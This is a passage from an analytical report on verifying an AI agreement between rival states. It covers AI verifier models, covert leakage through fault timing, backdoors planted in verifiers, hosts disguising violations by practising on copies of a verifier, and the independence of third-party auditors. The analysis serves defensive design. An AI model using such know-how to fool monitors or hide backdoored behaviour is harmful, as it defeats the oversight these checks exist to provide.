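The timing of the faults can carry additional information. If B can cause up to five faults in 500 checks, it can choose from about 2.6 × 10¹¹ patterns, which can carry

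log₂(2.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 38 bits.

B could use them to learn the answers to 38 yes-or-no questions about A's research. Without a limit on faults, 500 checks could leak up to 500 bits.

### Why many weak checks may not add up

B's verifier may be much worse than A's, but B could try to compensate by checking more often. Suppose B's verifier has only a 5 percent chance of catching a violation in each check. After 59 independent checks, the chance of detection is

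1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%.

This assumes that every check examines evidence of the violation. For random samples, Cankaya replaces the 5 percent in the calculation with the share of records that are false, and assumes that every check recognises a false record. If 1 percent of A's records show forbidden work, 300 such checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If B's verifier recognises only 5 percent of those records when it sees them, it needs about 6,000 checks to have the same chance.

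The checks also have to be independent. If A has practised on a copy of B's verifier, it may have found a disguise that works every time. In all three cases below, B's average chance of detection in a single check is 5 percent:

| What B faces | Chance of detection after 59 checks |
|---|---|
| Each check has an independent 5% chance of success | 95% |
| A has a 90% chance of having a perfect disguise; if it does not, each check has a 50% chance of success | 10% |
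| A has a 95% chance of having a perfect disguise; if it does not, every check succeeds | 5% |

In the last case, 59 checks are no more likely than one to detect the violation. If A is certain to have a perfect disguise, B will never detect the violation, however often it checks.

B therefore needs checks that do not all fail for the same reason. It could use several verifiers with different designs and training data, so that A would have to fool them all with the same records. Cankaya recommends similar variety among the computers in the sealed room, which should have independently sourced parts and share little code. AI models are harder to vary, because developers train them on much of the same text, and tricks that fool one model often fool others.

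B could also recheck old records with a new verifier. The host has already committed to the records and must keep them, so it cannot rewrite them to fool the new model. It also could not have practised on that model, which did not exist when the records were made. Cankaya makes a similar argument for allowing later checks with newer software. The records would never have to leave A's facility, but detection might come too late, as with later audits of the weights.

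### Letting the weaker state build the verifier

For inspections of A, A and B could instead use a single verifier that B builds and A certifies. No published proposal for AI verifiers appears to recommend this arrangement. The argument for it follows from the definitions of authentication and certification.

Each state would inspect the other with a model it had built itself. When B inspects A, A, which has better auditors, would search B's model for hidden behaviour. The roles would be reversed when A inspects B.

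*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar division for nuclear inspections. The host supplies the hardware that processes the secret measurements, and the inspector supplies the software that runs on it. Each also supplies its own device for communicating the result. In the AI version, A would supply the computer and B the model. B would still need a way to check that A's computer ran the model correctly.

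#### Could B hide a leak from A?

B might be able to plant a backdoor that even A's auditors could not find. A could still limit the damage by using the same one-bit filter that B would use when it is the host.

B also could not make many false accusations to send itself information without making A suspicious. If B made at most five in 500 inspections, the total leak would again be about 38 bits.

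B has no equivalent protection if A builds the model, because a filter cannot correct a false verdict. This is a strong reason for the inspector to build the verifier.

However, A could still face a false accusation that it could disprove only by letting someone else examine its records.

#### Could A deceive B's model?

This arrangement works less well against a host that can outwit the model, either by practising on the copy the host receives for certification or by using research the model does not understand.

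B could make practice harder by keeping the weights secret on its own computer in a sealed room, but A would have to accept this "black box" next to its secrets. A would also have to keep or destroy the computer afterwards, because it would have read secret records.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for B's computer. A would run B's model on its own hardware and prove that the model had produced the verdict from the committed logs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to produce such a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model reading 2,048 tokens. At that rate, a log of two million tokens, read in separate pieces, would take about 218 hours on one chip, or just over two hours on 100 chips. But A would need the model's weights to run it, so A could practise deceiving the model.

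B must also be able to build a sufficiently capable model. China probably could, since its best open-weight model was only about three months behind the leading US model in December 2026. Most other states would have to adapt a foreign model and would risk inheriting any backdoors in it.

#### Using both models

B could use its own model together with one from A, and investigate if either answered "not compliant". Suppose A's model catches 90 percent of violations if it is honest and none if it has a backdoor, while B's catches 40 percent. If A's model is honest and the two models make independent mistakes, together they catch

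1 − (0.1 × 0.6) = 94%.

If A's model has a backdoor, B still catches 40 percent, as it would with its own model alone. But using both models produces more false alarms, because either model can raise one.

This protection works only if B keeps taking its own model's warnings seriously. When the two models disagree, B's officials may be tempted to believe A's because it is usually right. A backdoor in A's model would then be enough to hide a violation that B's own model had caught.

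## What a third party can add and why it may not be neutral

When the two states' verifiers disagree, or B accuses A, the stronger state, of planting a backdoor, neither state will simply accept the other's judgement. They could bring in a third party, C, such as another state or an international organisation. C could most easily help by settling disputes, because confirming a backdoor takes much less skill than finding one. To find one, C might need models, chips and staff that it can get only from A, and B would then have reason to doubt C's findings.

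### Four jobs for a third party

C could do any of four jobs. The requirements below follow from the checks that A and B have to make, not from a published proposal.

| Job | Skill | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing the verifier for B | Close to that of A's best auditors | The weights, the training data and permission to train copies | From A |
| Building the verifier | Enough to build a model that understands the host's research | Realistic sample records, but not the secret ones | Mainly from the host |
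| Running a third computer | Enough to run a competent verifier on secure hardware | The host's secret records, inside a sealed room | From both states, including in its chips and model |
| Settling disputes | Enough to repeat a test and weigh the evidence | The disputed weights and sometimes secret records | From both states |

B most needs help with auditing. A might let C examine weights and training methods that it would never show a rival, provided C told B only whether it had found a backdoor. But B would then have to judge C as well as the verifier. In the earlier example, B thought there was a 20 percent chance of a backdoor and needed an audit that would catch at least 56 percent of them. Suppose C's audit catches 90 percent if C is independent and none if A secretly controls C. If *c* is the chance that A controls C, the audit's detection rate is

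0.9 × (1 − *c*),

so B can accept the verifier only if *c* is below about 38 percent. That sounds generous, but *c* has to be the chance that A controls C if A has planted a backdoor. A state willing to plant one would also try harder to control the auditor.

If C builds the verifier, it could plant a backdoor, but it would need the host's help to get a secret trigger into the records. The larger problem is finding a builder. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models. C could adapt an open-weight model, but the best ones are Chinese, so a verifier for a US-China agreement would start from a model that one of the parties had trained.

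C could also run a computer next to those of A and B. Harack and colleagues propose something similar on a larger scale, a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run computations on private data without exposing them. It may seem natural to let the majority of the three computers decide, but this could make cheating easier. Suppose A has broken the agreement and its own computer answers "compliant". B's computer catches 60 percent of violations and C's catches 80 percent, independently. Both must catch the violation to outvote A's computer, and the chance of that is

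0.6 × 0.8 = 48%,

which is less than B's computer would catch alone. If either computer could trigger an investigation, the figure would be 92 percent.

Majority voting reduces false alarms. If B's and C's computers each wrongly flag 1 percent of innocent records, 3,000 checks would produce an average of 0.3 false majority verdicts, compared with about 60 investigations if either computer could trigger one. But if A secretly controls C's computer, A has two of the three votes and can always outvote B. A safer rule would use C's verdict to decide how thoroughly to investigate B's warning, not whether to dismiss it.

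Disputes are easier for C to handle if B has found a trigger, because C can repeat B's test on the signed copy of the weights. Deciding whether A planted the fault is harder and may require A's training records. C could also help B answer a false accusation, because B could open its records to C instead of A.

Daley suggests that a jointly trusted panel could handle sensitive tests of a verification system, keeping the methods secret but publishing the conclusions and how uncertain they are. The panel would be useless if either state distrusted how it handled information or described its results.

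### Who inspects under arms control agreements

Rival states have usually inspected each other directly. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. Two analyses from the centre's April 2026 research event examine 99 verification mechanisms, or separate arrangements for checking compliance, from 1959 to 2015.

| Who inspects | Bilateral mechanisms (61) | Multilateral mechanisms (38) |
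|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| An institution | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) reports that bodies created by the treaty carry out 26 percent of the 38 multilateral mechanisms and outside bodies carry out 21 percent. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) gives a single figure of 47.4 percent for all institutions. The figures agree, because the two shares correspond to 10 and 8 mechanisms, and 18 out of 38 is 47.4 percent. Including the three bilateral cases, institutions carry out 21 of all 99 mechanisms.

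Chennery and colleagues trace these mechanisms to 31 agreements, as does the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Trust but Quantify*, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33. The reason for the difference is unclear, but it doesn't affect the percentages, which are shares of mechanisms rather than agreements.

The obvious precedent for a US-China agreement is direct inspection. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Inspectors at a factory gate could tell whether a truck carried a banned missile, but the state that is behind in AI may be unable to tell whether a set of weights contains a backdoor.

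The data also cover only agreements that states concluded, and two states that could not inspect each other may never have signed one. A treaty with many mechanisms counts many times, so a few detailed agreements between Washington and Moscow could account for much of the 95 percent.

Institutions matter more when one state suspects another of cheating. Chennery and colleagues find that institutions conduct 9 of the 13 challenge inspections (checks of a suspected violation) in the data. Challenge inspections make up 9 of the 21 institutional mechanisms, compared with 4 of the 78 in which the parties inspect each other. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the United States and China could inspect each other routinely and leave disputed cases to a third party.

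Even then, somebody has to start the process. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have not used formal challenge inspections against violators backed by a great power. The United States and China are great powers themselves, so other states might be even more reluctant to accuse them. The proposed remedy is an inspection that starts automatically when monitoring shows an anomaly. A and B could apply the same rule whenever their verifiers disagree.

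### How the test-ban data centre helps weaker states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how an institution can supply expertise while leaving the final judgement to states. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, is completing a network of 337 facilities that detect signs of nuclear explosions. Almost 90 percent are fully operational.

The stations send their data in real time to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software analyses the data first, and human analysts then review the results. As the CTBTO explains, the centre sends both the raw data and its analysis to national data centres, whose experts advise their governments. Each state can then decide for itself whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test.

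A state with few experts can use the centre's analysis, and a state with many can check that analysis against the raw data. These checks also protect the state with fewer experts, because the centre's staff know that a more skilled member might expose a false result.

The CTBTO helps weaker states do more of the work themselves. Since 2022, its *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* has offered training to all members and computer systems to some of the poorest and most isolated. The organisation also provides a standard software package for analysing the data.

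C could help B's auditors in much the same way, with scanners, training and a collection of backdoored models to practise on. It could also give B the full record of its audit, so B could repeat any step it doubted. However, A would supply the evidence about its own verifier and could choose what training data to hand over, whereas a state that tests a nuclear weapon cannot choose which seismic waves reach its neighbours. A might also object to giving B the weights, which are the closest equivalent to the centre's raw data.

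Shared testing can begin before states agree on a treaty. Daley notes that a group of scientific experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the test-ban system. AI changes too quickly for a process that long, so Daley recommends short rounds of testing that states can revise as they learn.

The test-ban treaty is still not in force. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reports that 178 states have ratified it, but it cannot take effect until all of 44 named states have ratified, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation, still shares data, but it cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect.

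### Crypto AG and the UN inspectors in Iraq

Crypto AG shows that being based in a neutral country does not guarantee neutrality. The company sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, and Swissinfo reports that it did so under the guise of Swiss neutrality. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged the machines so that they could read customers' messages. According to a secret CIA history cited in a news report reproduced by CIMPLE (2020), the machines supplied about 40 percent of the foreign communications that US codebreakers processed in the 1980s.

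A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company. The service later worked with those agencies to gather information. According to SecurityWeek, the Swiss government learned of the arrangement only in late 2019. So for decades, Swiss ministers could have honestly assured a customer that they knew of no backdoor. B would face the same problem if it relied on a neutral government's word about an auditor.

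Swissinfo notes that the states under surveillance stayed particularly quiet after it was exposed, because complaining would have meant admitting their own negligence. B might likewise hesitate to announce that an auditor it had chosen was working for A, which would make exposure less of a deterrent.

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, relied on member states for intelligence. The US government acknowledged installing equipment in Iraq that intercepted coded radio messages from Iraqi security services, and said it did so in cooperation with UNSCOM to help find hidden weapons. The Arms Control Association, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest for itself. US officials blamed Iraq, saying that the institutions that guarded its illicit weapons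 also guarded the regime.

*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999) made a more serious allegation about a separate operation. It reported that US intelligence had placed agents and equipment in UN teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, US spokesmen refused to comment directly. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and two successive heads of UNSCOM, Rolf Ekeus and Richard Butler, denied knowing of such an operation.

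Participants also disagreed about who controlled the acknowledged eavesdropping. Ekeus said UN inspectors ran it, according to an article republished by the Global Policy Forum. Scott Ritter, a former team leader, agreed about the early years but said the United States took over in March 1998, after pressing British and Israeli intelligence to stop helping.

In January 1999, officials and diplomats said that reports of US spying made the Iraq inspection system less likely to survive (Crossette, 1999, *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*). The system was already in deep trouble because inspections had stopped with the US and British air strikes of December 1998, Iraq was refusing to disarm, and the Security Council was divided.

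UNSCOM needed equipment from a powerful member and could not be sure how that member used it. C would be in a similar position if it examined B's records with a model or computer that A had supplied. During a routine inspection, B could protect itself with a filter that released only the verdict. B would be at greater risk in a dispute, when C's staff might have to read the records themselves.

### Who could do the job now

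Britain's AI Security Institute is the strongest existing candidate. It lists more than 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year and priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. Leading companies also let it test their models before release.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that the institute could be an honest broker, partly because it belongs to neither AI superpower. China would have reasons to doubt that. The institute shares its findings with allied governments, and a former interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It has also assessed a Chinese model jointly with its US counterpart. Several of its leaders used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which gives them valuable experience but could add to China's doubts.

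The UK AI Security Institute's access to US models also depends on the US government. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. One reason a US official gave was "Because they're American companies". The White House dropped the request after 17 days.

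Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to demand models. A law could help, but the parliamentary committee notes that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction.

Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to an international network that also has members in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States. The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network has completed its first guidance on good practice. Several members already use the institute's open-source testing software, which could become a common tool for audits. But the network includes the United States but not China, so as a whole it would hardly look neutral to Beijing.

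A state with good relations with both rivals, such as Singapore, might be easier for them to accept. But neither Singapore nor Switzerland builds frontier models, and either would probably have to import the chips and much of the expertise for an audit. After the Crypto AG affair, a Swiss auditor would also have to show that Switzerland's intelligence service was not working with A's.

A treaty secretariat could answer to both states from the start. Daley describes a jointly governed technical body that would check records of chip use and ask for closer access when something looked wrong. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation modelled partly on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has about 100 inspectors.

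Recruiting AI auditors would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. Paying 100 auditors as much as those engineers would cost $50 million to $300 million a year, which two great powers could easily afford. Loyalty may be harder to secure. The chemical weapons body limits inspectors to seven years, and an AI auditor on a similar contract might hope to work next for a company under inspection.

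Money and staff would not remove the technical uncertainty. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the British institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

### Can a third party depend on the stronger state?

All these candidates would probably need something from A to audit its strongest models. How much this matters depends on whether A could use its influence to refuse C access, obtain the secrets C learns, or make C report falsely that a verifier is sound.

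A refusal is the least dangerous of these because B can see it. The British institute knew that it had not received Mythos 5.1, and so did the public. A treaty could suspend the verifier automatically if A withheld anything C needed. A would only have to give C the verifier, which could be an older model, and the material needed to audit it, not every new model.

C could reduce its dependence in other ways. It could run its audit with both American and Chinese models, so that A would have to corrupt or mislead both. Before the agreement began, it could buy enough chips to keep working through a later export ban, and it could repeat important calculations on chips from different makers. Independent staff would be harder to find, because people usually learn to examine the strongest models by working with the companies that build them.

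Hidden control is the real danger, because B would receive a false assurance and no warning. Suppose B's own audit has a 10 percent chance of catching a backdoor and C's has an 80 percent chance if C is independent. If B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A controls C, it should estimate the combined chance of detection as

1 − (0.9 × 0.6) = 46%.

But A knows whether it controls C. A faces only B's 10 percent chance of detecting a violation if it does, and an 82 percent chance of detection if it does not. An auditor of doubtful independence may therefore deter A much less than B's average estimate suggests, so B should keep its own audit.

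B could make control harder by choosing auditors at random after A hands over the verifier. If A secretly controls two of five qualified institutions and B picks one, there is a 40 percent chance that A controls the choice. If B picks two, the chance that A controls both is

(2/5) × (1/4) = 10%.

Each extra auditor also creates another opportunity to steal the weights. A might therefore insist that all audits run on computers in its own facility, but C would then depend on A for the equipment to check A's work.
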